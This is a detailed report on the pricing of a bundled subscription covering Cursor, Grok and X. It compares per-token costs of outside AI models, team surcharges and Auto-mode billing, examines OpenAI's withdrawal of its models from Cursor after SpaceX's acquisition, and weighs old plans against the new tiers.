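| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $1.13 |
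| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.15 |

Grok 4.7 is not especially cheap once the pool is empty. It has the lowest output price of the models that charge $2 or more for input, but the highest price for cached input in the table, and agents use a lot of cached input. If the job involved 8 million cached tokens instead of 5 million, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 would both cost $5.60. Above 8 million, Opus would be cheaper.

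These comparisons hold only if every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens, how much they write and how many attempts they need. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it fails twice before it finds a bug.

### Costs the example leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for cache writes, which store text so that the model can reuse it cheaply. Cursor lists cache writes at 1.25 times the normal input price for these two companies' models and has no separate charge for Grok or Gemini. If the agent stored all the fresh input in the example, GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $6.50 instead of $6.00.

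Pauses can cost more than that. According to Anthropic's price page, text stored at the rate Cursor lists stays in the cache for five minutes. Reading a 200,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5 from the cache costs 4 cents. If the programmer pauses long enough for the cache to expire, storing the conversation again costs $1.00.

Very long requests change the ranking too. OpenAI charges $8, $0.80 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol on requests too long for its standard rates, and Grok 4.7 costs twice as much above 256,000 input tokens. Opus 5.5 keeps the same rates up to a million tokens. If every request in the example were long enough for the higher rates, Sol would cost $11.00 and Grok $8.20, while Opus would still cost $5.00. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a much lower threshold, and Cursor lists it at five times its normal rates for requests above 100,000 input tokens.

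### Are these really the makers' prices?

Cursor's rates for outside models mostly match the makers' own. Anthropic's page from early October lists the same rates for Opus 5.5, including the cached price, and OpenAI's page lists the same rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, from OpenAI, gives $2 and $12 for Terra. In May, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2, $0.20 and $12 for requests of up to 200,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 is too new for Anthropic's October page, but Zed, a rival code editor that publishes the makers' prices beside its own, also lists $8 and $40.

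The only mismatch is the price of cached input with Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Cursor charges $0.10 while Anthropic's October page and Zed's table both list $0.20. At $0.20 the example job would cost $3.00 instead of $2.50. Anthropic may have cut the price after October without Zed updating its table, or Cursor may be charging less than the list price.

List prices change often, and Cursor's customers get both the cuts and the increases. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, gives Sol's earlier rates as $5, $0.50 and $30, at which the example job would have cost $8.00. OpenAI promised the lower price only until 21 November at the earliest, but Cursor still listed it later that month. (OpenAI had also said it would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November.)

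Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) reports that all rates for Google's Gemini 4 Argon double on 1 December, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) gives the same date. If Cursor has passed on the increase, the example job now costs $5.00 with Argon, more than with Grok. Rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash are due to double on 1 January 2027.

### The surcharge for teams

Individuals pay only the list price. Businesses on Teams and Enterprise also pay the Cursor Token Rate, a surcharge of $0.25 per million tokens on most outside models. It applies to fresh input, cached input and output. The example job uses 5.6 million tokens, so the surcharge is $1.40.

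The rate is small relative to an output price of $20, but most of an agent's tokens are cached and cost far less. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the surcharge on a cached token is two and a half times the token's own price.

| Model | Job on an individual plan | Job on Teams | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.00 | $7.40 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $6.40 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $3.20 | $4.60 | 44% |
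| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.50 | $3.90 | 56% |
| Grok 4.7, once the pool is empty | $4.10 | $4.10 | None |

Cursor makes three exceptions:

- Grok and Composer, its own group of models, carry no surcharge.
- Requests through Auto's Cost mode carry none either.
- Outside models are exempt if their cached price is below $0.10 per million tokens at every price level.

The last exception appears to cover Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sonnet 5.5 just misses it because its cached price is exactly $0.10. Gemini 3.8 Flash could lose its exemption in January if its cached price doubles to $0.15. The example job on Teams would then cost $3.65 instead of $1.13.

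A company cannot avoid the surcharge by using its own API key. If its programmers connect an Anthropic key and run the example job on Opus 5.5, Anthropic bills the company $5.00 and Cursor charges another $1.40.

### How Auto chooses a model and who pays

The price of a request through Auto depends on the mode. Individuals can use only Cost mode, while businesses can also use Balance and Intelligence.

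Cost mode is the exception to the prepaid credit rule. Cursor treats each Cost mode request as a request to one of its own models and deducts it from the weekly pool, even if Claude or GPT writes the answer. If Cost mode sent the whole example job to GPT-5.6 Sol, a subscriber with enough left in the pool would pay nothing extra, whereas choosing Sol from the menu would cost $6.00.

Subscribers cannot choose which model Cost mode uses, so they cannot use it to get unlimited Claude for free. Cursor also does not publish how much of the pool a Cost request uses when an outside model answers it. SpaceXSI pays the outside maker for those requests, so it has a financial reason to send most Cost requests to Grok or Composer.

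In Balance and Intelligence, a small program called a classifier judges the type and difficulty of each task and picks a model. It might send a variable rename to a cheap model and a bug that spans many files to an expensive one. If the classifier picks Grok or Composer, the request uses the pool. If it picks an outside model, the team pays the list price from its credit, plus the surcharge where it applies.

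A team can therefore spend credit on outside models without anyone choosing one. In September, Cursor described Balance as the default mode for new users. In its August documentation, which predates the new plan, Cursor said it hid the chosen model from programmers unless an administrator decided to show it. Its reason was that people should judge the answer on its merits, not by the model's name. Hiding the model is reasonable for judging quality, but it makes costs harder to follow.

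According to the same documentation, administrators could turn off up to two of the three modes and lock the whole team to Auto. A team locked to Cost mode would keep its main requests on the weekly pools, though subagents could still run outside models at extra cost.

The billing rules for Auto have changed several times. When Cursor introduced the new modes in July, Cost mode had its own fixed token price. On 24 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded a change that charged all three modes at the list price of whichever model answered. Under the X Subscription, Cost mode now draws on the weekly pool. Advice about Auto from the summer is therefore unreliable for new subscribers, and the current rules may also change.

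### Fair pricing or a push towards Grok?

SpaceXSI presents the arrangement as simple and fair, telling customers on its price page that "You pay for exactly what you use" and that they can set spending caps. On this view, Cursor is just passing on the makers' prices. A more skeptical view is that charging separately for Claude, GPT and Gemini pushes programmers towards the models that SpaceXSI owns.

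The prices for individuals support SpaceXSI's account. They closely match the model makers' list prices, and Cursor adds no markup. Zed adds 10%, so the example job on GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $6.60 there. Cursor charges 10% extra to keep data in a particular region, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

SpaceXSI may profit on outside models even if Cursor charges users list prices. Anthropic offers negotiated discounts to some high-volume customers, and Cursor is a very large buyer. If Cursor pays less than the list price, it keeps the difference. Neither company publishes the terms.

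SpaceXSI also has a business reason to leave outside models out of the monthly fee. It runs Grok on its own computers but has to pay Anthropic whenever a subscriber uses Claude, so a generous Claude allowance could cost it more than the subscription brings in. In July 2025, Willison suggested that the era of investors subsidizing tokens might be ending. A few weeks earlier, Cursor had moved from a fixed number of requests to usage-based charges. Many customers ran up unexpected bills after that change, and Cursor offered refunds.

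Because outside models are charged separately, a few expensive Claude requests cannot empty The X Subscription's pool. TokenPlans traced the complaints it collected about several coding services to dollar allowances that subscribers used up quickly on expensive models at API prices. One GitHub Copilot subscriber reported that two requests to Sonnet 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had used a whole month's allowance and almost $8 more. On The X Subscription, such requests still cost just as much, and the subscriber pays for all of them separately.

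The pool gives subscribers a financial reason to choose Grok. By the rough minimum estimated earlier, Premium's pool was worth more than $30 a month at launch, enough for Grok 4.7 to do at least seven jobs like the one in the example. For those seven jobs, a subscriber would pay only the $30 fee with Grok, but another $35 with Opus 5.5 or $17.50 with Sonnet 5.5. Someone who slightly prefers Claude might well decide the difference in quality isn't worth the money, particularly for routine work.

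The incentive to use Grok weakens or even reverses when the pool runs out. The example job then costs $4.10 with Grok, $3.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2.50 with Sonnet 5.5. People who regularly finish their allowance therefore have a good reason to try an outside model for the rest of the week. SpaceXSI could have set a lower price for cached input if it wanted to keep these users on Grok.

For teams, the surcharge strengthens the push toward Grok. It changes Gemini 3.1 Pro from 90 cents cheaper than Grok for the example job to 50 cents more expensive. The makers' prices cannot be the reason for the surcharge, since companies pay it even when they use their own keys and Cursor buys no tokens for them. Cursor has its own costs for handling each request, but it also has them for Grok requests and for individual users. However, the surcharge is older than The X Subscription, so SpaceXSI did not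 invent it to sell this plan.

The rules for Auto, the system that chooses between models, offer weaker evidence. Cursor's *Changelog* from July lists Grok 4.5 as a required option for Auto, so a team that blocked Grok 4.5 could not use Auto. Cursor explained that Auto needs a capable, inexpensive model to save money. This is plausible, although a cheap model from another company might have done the same job.

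Individuals pay a fair price for outside models, but the plan still gives them a strong reason to use Grok first. Cost recovery explains why the fee does not include Claude, but not why Plus subscribers cannot use their own keys or why teams pay a surcharge to use theirs.

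## OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor and the supply of outside models

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It is unclear whether GPT disappeared from Cursor that day. Cursor still offered Claude in late November.

### What happened on 12 November

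Two pages of Cursor's documentation gave no warning that access to OpenAI's models was ending. On 12 November, *Available models* still recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for complex, multi-step tasks. On 27 November, Cursor's pricing page still listed OpenAI as a supplier and said Premium subscribers could pay for GPT with prepaid credit.

This does not prove that GPT still worked, because companies often leave old text in their help pages. However, Cursor must have edited the table on its price page during the autumn, because the table includes Claude Fable 5.2, which was not yet on Anthropic's own price page in early October. Cursor left the GPT models in the table, but it may have made that edit before 12 November.

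No available source settles the question. The two companies may have agreed on a later date. In early September, an OpenAI help article described 12 November as a proposed date that both companies still had to confirm. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, said the team was in discussions with OpenAI, according to the news site Digital Pakistan. Alternatively, OpenAI may have ended the supply on schedule and Cursor may have been slow to update its pages. A programmer who wants Premium mainly for GPT should check with Cursor before paying.

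In August, OpenAI refused to supply any future models to Cursor, including Astra, which it has since released. The newest OpenAI model that Cursor recommended on 12 November was GPT-5.6. So even if the older models still work, people who choose GPT in Cursor are probably using a model a generation behind OpenAI's latest.

### The right to cancel

OpenAI used a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave a contract if the other gets a new owner. Companies ask for such clauses because they may trust the business they signed with but not a later buyer. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that its custom agreement with Cursor gave the company only a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

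The contract is not public, but the dates are consistent with a clause requiring any cancellation to take effect within 90 days of the sale. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and OpenAI set the shutoff for 12 November, exactly 90 days later, which it described as the latest date it could choose. OpenAI gave notice on 28 August, leaving Cursor 76 days to prepare.

If this reading is right, OpenAI could not wait a year to see how SpaceX behaved. The State of AI, an industry publication, describes the clause as a narrow window and OpenAI's only way out of the agreement. Once the window closed, OpenAI might have had to keep supplying Cursor until the contract expired or it could show that SpaceX had broken the terms.

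Until the shutoff, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had. The newest were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which Cursor had added in July.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave two examples.

The first concerns Twitter, which OpenAI says broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) identifies the contract as a data licensing deal. The dispute shows that OpenAI had a grievance, but it is weak evidence of how Cursor would handle GPT.

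In the second, more relevant example, Musk admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models. Distillation means training a model on a strong model's answers. The new model can gain some of the strong model's ability without its developer seeing the original training data or the strong model's internal settings. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms are similar, which makes it harder for Musk to dismiss the rule as unreasonable. xAI now operates as SpaceXSI, which develops Grok and sells Cursor.

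Cursor would be an unusually good place to collect such answers. The market research firm IDC points out in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the editor produces a large stream of OpenAI output for writing code, finding faults, reviewing changes and using tools. Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Cursor had also already worked on a competing model, Grok 4.5. IDC stresses that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, so the concern is about what a new owner might do.

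OpenAI also said it was withholding Astra because, as models become more capable, it has to be more certain that customers use them within its terms. The statement links Astra's name to a post about critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI may have been thinking of hacking as well as distillation.

### How Cursor, Musk and Anthropic replied

Truell played down the loss, saying OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* cites the figure as a sign that Cursor depends on OpenAI far less than the headlines suggest.

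The 5% is hard to interpret because outlets describe it differently. Tom's Guide calls it model traffic, Hart calls it AI traffic, and the news site Forkast calls it user traffic. A share of requests could differ a lot from a share of tokens, spending or people. The figure also depends on whether Truell counted Tab completions, which run only on Cursor's built-in models. If half of all requests were Tab completions, OpenAI's 5% of the total would be 10% of the requests where a programmer could have chosen GPT.

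Truell also had an obvious interest in reassuring customers. Forkast argues that treating 5% as trivial ignores the practical problems for developers who rely on GPT. That seems fair, because an average across all users doesn't show the effect on a team that built its daily work around one model. But the figure predates The X Subscription, which gave programmers a financial reason to choose Grok, so GPT's share may well have fallen since.

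Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy", according to Forkast. He had already sued OpenAI, claiming that the two men had betrayed its original mission, but a jury had dismissed the case earlier in the year on timing grounds. IDC thinks his reply understates what SpaceX stood to lose, since Cursor would have fewer leading models to offer and would depend more on Anthropic.

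The State of AI reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would increase the computing power it devotes to Claude inside Cursor. Cursor's November price table includes the new Fable 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic was still supplying its latest models.

Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another AI code editor, when OpenAI moved to buy it. IDC suspects that Cursor got better treatment because Anthropic needs SpaceX's computers. In May, Anthropic had agreed to take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Creators AI's *Musk v. OpenAI*. IDC's explanation is plausible but inferred from the two companies' interests.

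If IDC is right, Claude's availability in Cursor depends partly on a separate deal that Cursor's subscribers have no say in. If Claude were withdrawn too, teams would notice quickly. On 12 November, Cursor recommended that teams let Auto choose between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, and warned that blocking both would disable the Balance and Intelligence modes. Without GPT, those modes would rely heavily on Claude unless Cursor changed the rule.

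### What a personal API key restores

OpenAI's help article lists three ways programmers can keep using GPT in Cursor without Cursor's supply contract. They can enter their own OpenAI key, connect an account with a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, or install the extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Route | Where GPT works | Who bills for it | Plan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
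| Cursor's own supply, if it continues | Cursor's chat and agents, including cloud agents | SpaceXSI, from prepaid credit | Premium or above |
| Personal OpenAI key | Chat and agent on the user's computer | OpenAI | Premium or above |
| Azure, Bedrock or a similar service | Chat and agent on the user's computer | The cloud provider | Premium or above |
| Codex extension | A separate Codex panel | OpenAI | Probably any |

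A key restores access only for chat and agent requests in the desktop app. It does not work for Tab completions, Auto, cloud agents, automations or the command-line version of Cursor, all of which need models that Cursor supplies. A programmer could therefore use a key to have GPT fix a bug while the laptop is open, but not to run the same job overnight on a remote server.

The two companies also disagree about which models customers can use with their own API keys. OpenAI's article says that this depends on the customer's OpenAI account. As of 23 November, Cursor's *Bring your own API key* limited OpenAI support to "standard, non-reasoning chat models" but included every Claude model available through Anthropic's API. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Read literally, Cursor's rule would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which its July announcement recommended for tasks that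 need deeper reasoning.

User reports from the summer are consistent with this. In the July forum thread *This model does not support custom API*, a user reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models worked after they entered a key. In August, another user wrote in *Cannot use openai models* that their key failed with GPT-5.6 Luna in Cursor but worked when they sent a request directly to OpenAI from the command line. These are only two reports, and Cursor may have fixed the fault since.

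An older thread, *Cursor is sending Response API requests to Chat Completion API*, gives a likely technical cause. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex models required the Responses API, but Cursor sent requests made with personal keys through the Chat Completions API, so they failed. The suggested workaround was to turn the key off and use Cursor's built-in access, but that access has ended for the users who now need a key.

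Azure or Bedrock may be a better choice for companies that already have an account there. Cursor does not list the same restriction on reasoning models for either service. However, OpenAI warns that compatibility varies and that some model settings may not carry over.

Using a personal key also puts requests under the model maker's own privacy policy instead of Cursor's zero data retention policy, under which model makers do not keep customers' code. Cursor advises teams that rely on zero data retention to use its built-in models, so a company with strict rules about its code may have to give up GPT or negotiate its own terms with OpenAI.

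The Codex extension avoids most of these problems because it does not use Cursor's model menu. Subscribers sign in with ChatGPT or an OpenAI key and work in a panel beside their code. OpenAI's instructions do not require a paid Cursor plan, so the extension may let Plus subscribers use GPT inside the editor, even though they cannot enter a key in Cursor itself. The extension does not add GPT to Cursor's own agent, and subscribers would also need to pay OpenAI if they used more than a free account allows.

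### Did OpenAI act out of distrust or to help Codex?

According to The State of AI, an OpenAI executive told the news site The Decoder that the decision came down to trust. IDC also sees a commercial benefit for OpenAI. Cursor was one of the best places to use OpenAI's models for coding outside OpenAI's own products, so programmers who want the newest GPT with a tool designed around it now have more reason to choose Codex. IDC thinks this helps explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue from Cursor.

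In March, *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) already described competition from OpenAI and Anthropic as a threat to Cursor's future. Yet OpenAI supplied Cursor for nearly four years and provided GPT-5.6 as late as July, which seems to support its claim that it withdrew because of the new owner. But OpenAI may have continued until then only because its contract didn't let it leave earlier.

OpenAI's treatment of other editors is better evidence. Zed also competes with Codex, but it still sold access to GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn. If OpenAI simply wanted to push programmers towards Codex, it would have had a reason to withdraw from Zed too. A commercial motive is still possible, since Cursor is probably a much more important rival. But unlike Cursor, Zed has no owner that has admitted distilling OpenAI's models.

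The option to use personal keys is less consistent with OpenAI's explanation. Cursor sends every request through its own servers to prepare the final prompt, even when the programmer uses a personal key, so SpaceX could still see the prompts and perhaps the answers. If OpenAI's only aim were to keep its models' output away from SpaceX, it would have little reason to recommend personal keys.

IDC offers a partial answer. With personal keys, OpenAI has a direct contract with each customer, so it can trace suspicious use to an account and act against it. Fewer people would also set up a key, which would leave less output to collect. Keys may reduce the risk enough for OpenAI to accept it, particularly as blocking them would have angered its own API customers.

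Distrust is the more convincing explanation for why OpenAI cut off Cursor in particular. Musk's admission was recent and directly relevant, and the contract gave OpenAI little time to decide. The likely gain for Codex made the decision easier. The outcome of Truell's talks could help distinguish between the two motives. If OpenAI agreed to restore full access in return for audits and a firm ban on training Grok on its models' output, that would support OpenAI's account, because such a deal would not benefit Codex.

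## How the plan compares with the ones it replaces

Most people who paid for SuperGrok or X Premium+ get more from The X Subscription for the same money or less. Cursor subscribers who mainly use Claude pay more, because the new plan drops an allowance for outside models. They can keep their old plan, and most of them probably should.

### Prices before and after

The table gives the last monthly prices of the main older plans and the closest new tier for each.

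| Older plan | Old price | Closest new tier | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Premium | $8 | Plus | $8 | None |
| X Premium+ | $40 | Premium | $30 | $10 less |
| SuperGrok | $30 | Premium | $30 | None |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | Ultra | $200 | $100 less |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 | $10 more |
| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | Super | $100 | $40 more |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 | None |
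| Cursor Teams Standard, per seat | $40 | Premium seat | $30 | $10 less |
| Cursor Teams Premium, per seat | $120 | Super seat | $100 | $20 less |

Cursor publishes which new plans match its old ones, and SpaceXSI compares Premium with SuperGrok and X Premium+. The matches for X Premium and SuperGrok Heavy are less official. Plus costs the same as X Premium and has similar features on X, and Cursor ranked SuperGrok Heavy equal to its old Ultra plan for Grok Bot use.

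SpaceXSI says the new plan costs "roughly what a comparable standalone plan" for one of the products used to cost. That is true for X Premium, SuperGrok and Cursor Ultra, and the new plan is cheaper than Premium+ and SuperGrok Heavy were. But the claim is wrong for Cursor Pro and Pro+, whose subscribers would pay 50% and 67% more, respectively.

Annual subscribers to Cursor do slightly worse than the table suggests, because the old annual discount was larger. DevTools Review's *Cursor Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Pro at $192 a year, a fifth less than twelve monthly payments, whereas the new plan's annual discount is only a sixth. Ultra subscribers who paid annually spent $1,920 a year, compared with $2,000 for the new Ultra.

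### The $90 comparison

SpaceXSI advertises Premium as having the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, "previously $90/month combined". Their separate prices of $30, $20 and $40 do add up to $90. Someone who paid for all three saves $60 a month by switching to Premium.

Subscribers who bought fewer of the separate plans save less. SuperGrok and Cursor Pro together cost $50, so a subscriber to both saves $20. A subscriber to SuperGrok alone saves nothing, and a subscriber to Cursor Pro alone pays $10 more.

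People who bought only one product may still value the others, but probably at less than the old price, since nearly everyone who wanted Premium+ at $40 a month already had it. A SuperGrok user who would have paid $5 a month for fewer ads on X gains something worth $5 a month, even though Premium+ cost $40.

The overlap between the three plans was also a reason not to buy them all. According to Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*, Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+ each came with the same Grok Bot allowance, and a subscriber to all three still got only one.

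Premium also lacks Cursor Pro's allowance for using Claude, GPT and Gemini, so subscribers have to buy that separately. The allowance was worth at least $20 a month, according to the last published figure. Someone who used $20 of it a month would now pay $50 in total and save $40 instead of $60.

X Premium+ also came with a stronger promise about advertising. When X raised its price from $16 to $22 a month in 2024, it justified the increase partly by making the plan completely ad-free, according to Android Authority. Premium offers ad-free scrolling only on "most surfaces".

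The comparison also depends heavily on a later price rise. Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* reports that X raised the price of Premium+ again in early 2025, from $22 to $40 a month and from $229 to $395 a year. X left Basic at $3 and Premium at $8. With Premium+ at its 2024 price of $22, the same three plans would have cost $72. Premium+ subscribers who switch now will pay less than they did last month, but almost twice the $16 that X charged before the first increase.

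### What Cursor subscribers lose with the second pool

The older Cursor plans have two monthly pools of included use. The Cursor Models pool covers Grok and Composer, and the Other Models pool covers Claude, GPT and Gemini at their makers' prices. A Pro subscriber who uses up the Other Models pool can continue with Grok, or turn on extra use and pay for it afterwards. The new plan has a single weekly pool that covers only Grok and Composer.

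Cursor has changed what its $20 Pro plan includes before. Until June 2025, the plan included 500 requests a month to outside models. Each request to Anthropic's Sonnet counted as two, so a subscriber could send it 250 a month, however long they were. Cursor then replaced the count with limits based on computing cost, explaining that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, as Willison recorded.

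Amplifying estimates that a typical user got about 225 Sonnet 4 requests from the allowance that followed, only a tenth fewer than before. This suggests that the change mostly hurt people whose agents worked on long tasks. They had paid the same for a long request as for a short one, but after the change their allowance ran out much sooner.

Subscribers could spend the full allowances mentioned earlier ($20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Ultra) on outside models. Tech Dev Notes reported on 24 August 2026 that Cursor had removed the $20 figure from its documentation. The allowance remained, but Cursor no longer promised a specific amount. The calculations below assume that Cursor did not reduce it before October.

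At late-November prices, $20 would pay for four of the afternoon coding jobs described earlier using Claude Opus 5.5, or eight using Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the larger plans, the allowance was worth more than the subscription price. The table shows what happens to someone who used their whole allowance on Claude each month. It assumes they switch to Premium, the cheapest new tier with Claude, because the more expensive tiers only add more use of Grok and Composer.

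| Old plan | Old price | Claude use included | Premium plus the same Claude use | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | $100 | $40 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | $430 | $230 |

Subscribers to the old Ultra plan could get $2 of Claude usage for every dollar they paid. SpaceXSI has a clear reason to stop selling that, particularly now that it also makes a competing model. Subscribers who never chose an outside model lose nothing, and they no longer help subsidize those who did.

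### Five buyers

An X user who pays $8 a month for X Premium would lose little by moving to Plus. The price is the same, the checkmark and creator tools carry over, and Plus adds the restricted version of Cursor and an allowance for Grok. Annual subscribers may save a few dollars, because Plus costs $80 a year and X charged $84 for Premium in 2024. The extra products may make no practical difference to someone who only posts on X. Subscribers to the $3 Basic plan have no equivalent and would have to pay $5 more a month for Plus.

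Subscribers who pay $40 a month for Premium+ have the clearest saving. Premium costs $10 less a month, or $95 less a year with annual payment, and includes the full version of Cursor. The main drawback is its weaker promise about ads. Subscribers who chose Premium+ only to avoid ads might want to check where ads still appear on Premium before switching.

A SuperGrok user who pays $30 would pay the same for Premium and also get Cursor and the paid X features. SpaceXSI promises a larger allowance too. The main risk is that coding in Cursor draws on the same allowance as Grok. Someone who uses only Grok should benefit if the allowance is as large as promised.

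SuperGrok Heavy subscribers have more reason to be careful about switching, even though the new Ultra plan costs $100 less. During the summer, Cursor gave people who linked a Heavy subscription a free Cursor Ultra plan for as long as they kept Heavy. Cursor now describes linking as a way to get Grok Bot use and not a Cursor plan, so the offer appears to have ended for newcomers. Someone who still has the free plan and uses $400 of Claude a month pays $300 in total, but would pay $600 for the same amount of Claude with the new Ultra plan.

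The fourth buyer pays $20 for Cursor Pro and mostly uses Claude. Since extra use costs the makers' list prices on both the old and new plans, the difference is easy to calculate:

extra monthly cost of Premium = $10 + the Claude use that Pro included, up to $20

If this programmer uses $12 of Claude a month, they now pay only the $20 fee, but would pay $42 on Premium. With $60 of Claude use, the monthly bill would rise from $60 to $90. Above $20 of Claude use, Premium would always cost $30 more.

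In return, Premium offers a larger Grok allowance, the Grok app and the X features. These would have to be worth $30 a month to a heavy Claude user to justify switching. Doing more work with Grok would reduce the bill, but the programmer could also do that on Pro, which has its own pool for Grok. Keeping Pro is the better choice for almost anyone in this position. New customers cannot choose Pro, so they pay $30 before using any Claude.

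A Cursor team on $40 seats would save $10 a seat by switching. Ten programmers would pay $300 a month instead of $400 and, according to SpaceXSI, get three times as much coding with its own models. But the old Teams seats also include a pool for outside models, which the new plan charges for separately, so the saving disappears once each programmer uses more than $10 of outside models a month. With the surcharge that teams pay, $10 covers fewer than two of the example jobs on Opus 5.5. If all ten programmers used $20 each, the new monthly bill would be $500.

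Whether a team gains therefore depends on which models it uses, which an administrator can check in the usage dashboard before switching. DevTools Review also lists an $80 monthly base fee for old Teams plans, which would make the new price look much better. This is probably a mistake, since neither Cursor's own list of old plans nor the copy of its price page in ChangeRadar's *Cursor* from 9 September includes the fee.

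### Does the new plan really include more use?

SpaceXSI promises more use per dollar than the old plans gave. It also says that every paid tier includes at least twice as much coding with SpaceXSI's own models as the comparable Cursor plan. If that is true, Cursor subscribers who use those models would get more per dollar. Premium would give at least twice as much as Pro for 1.5 times the price, which is at least a third more per dollar. Super would give at least a fifth more per dollar than Pro+, and the new Ultra would give at least twice as much per dollar as the old one.

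Neither promise covers outside models such as Claude.

Nobody outside the company can check the doubling directly, because Cursor has never published how large the old pool for its own models was. The proportions between plans allow a partial test. ChangeRadar's copy of the price page lists Pro+ with about three times the included use of Pro, and Ultra with about twenty times. The new tiers also have fixed proportions, with 4 for Premium, 15 for Super and 50 for Ultra.

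The old Ultra pool was 20 times the old Pro pool, so the new Ultra pool must be at least 40 times the old Pro pool to keep the promise. Premium's pool is 4/50 of the new Ultra pool, so it must be at least 3.2 times the old Pro pool.

| Old plan | Old pool | Minimum promised | New pool, if Ultra gets exactly 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Pro+ | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Ultra | 20 | 40 | 40 |

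If the promise holds for Ultra, people on Pro and Pro+ should get well over twice as much. This roughly matches what SpaceXSI promises teams. It says a Premium seat has three times the coding use of an old Teams seat, close to the 3.2 in the table, although the old Teams pool may have been a different size from Pro's.

The figure of twenty is the weak point, because Cursor's staff said in *Question about First-party models pool limits* that it described the plan's total volume and might not apply to the pool for Cursor's own models. If that pool was only ten times as large on Ultra as on Pro, SpaceXSI could keep its promise even if Premium included just twice as much as Pro.

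The starting point for the comparison is also unclear. According to a reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*, Cursor had already doubled the own-model pool on Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams in the summer, with no end date. The allowance for outside models stayed the same. SpaceXSI presumably means twice the pool subscribers had in October. If it measured from before the summer increase, someone switching from Pro would pay $10 more for the same amount of Grok and Composer.

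The new pool refills weekly, so people who work in bursts could have less to use in a busy week even if Premium gives twice Pro's monthly total. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so each week's share would be about 46% of the old monthly pool. If Premium gives 3.2 times the old total, the share would be 74%.

People who had both SuperGrok and Cursor Pro could also lose some use, because one allowance replaces their two. SpaceXSI's promises do not guarantee that the new pool is as large as the two old ones combined. If Premium's pool is 10 units, the promises mean that SuperGrok's allowance was below 10 and Pro's was at most 5, so someone who used both in full could have been using almost 15. Most people probably leave some of each unused, so few would notice the difference.

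### Keeping an old plan or switching

Existing subscribers can keep their old plan until they change or cancel it, and Cursor customers can still move between the old Cursor plans. For example, a Pro subscriber who needs more Claude usage can upgrade to the old Pro+ or Ultra, which new customers cannot buy. Cursor describes switching to The X Subscription as permanent, so subscribers who switch lose this option.

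The old plans currently offer the same four Cursor models as the new ones, including Grok 4.7. Cursor has not promised that they will get every future model, and its 2025 plan change is a discouraging precedent. Some customers kept their 500 monthly requests then, but Cursor later stopped adding the newest models to those requests, according to a reply in *Question about future model access for the 500 request-based plan*. Those customers could use the new models only at API prices plus 20%.

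In *Legacy personal plans?*, one early customer complained that the old plan included Claude Opus 4.6 but not the next two versions, even though Cursor listed all three at the same price. Customers also could not always keep the old plan. One subscriber, Andrea, learned in *Cursor Plan after 1st year* that an annual plan with 500 requests would move to the newer system automatically at renewal. Another customer reported that Cursor had moved their account without any action from them.

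Today's old plans may fare better, since they already charge the makers' prices for outside models, so new ones add no special burden. However, SpaceXSI has not said how long customers can keep their price and features. Customers who stay on Pro for the Claude allowance should check the terms before each renewal, and especially before making any change. In August, a reply in the forum thread *Discussion* warned customers on the 500-request plan that upgrading would permanently move them to the newer system.

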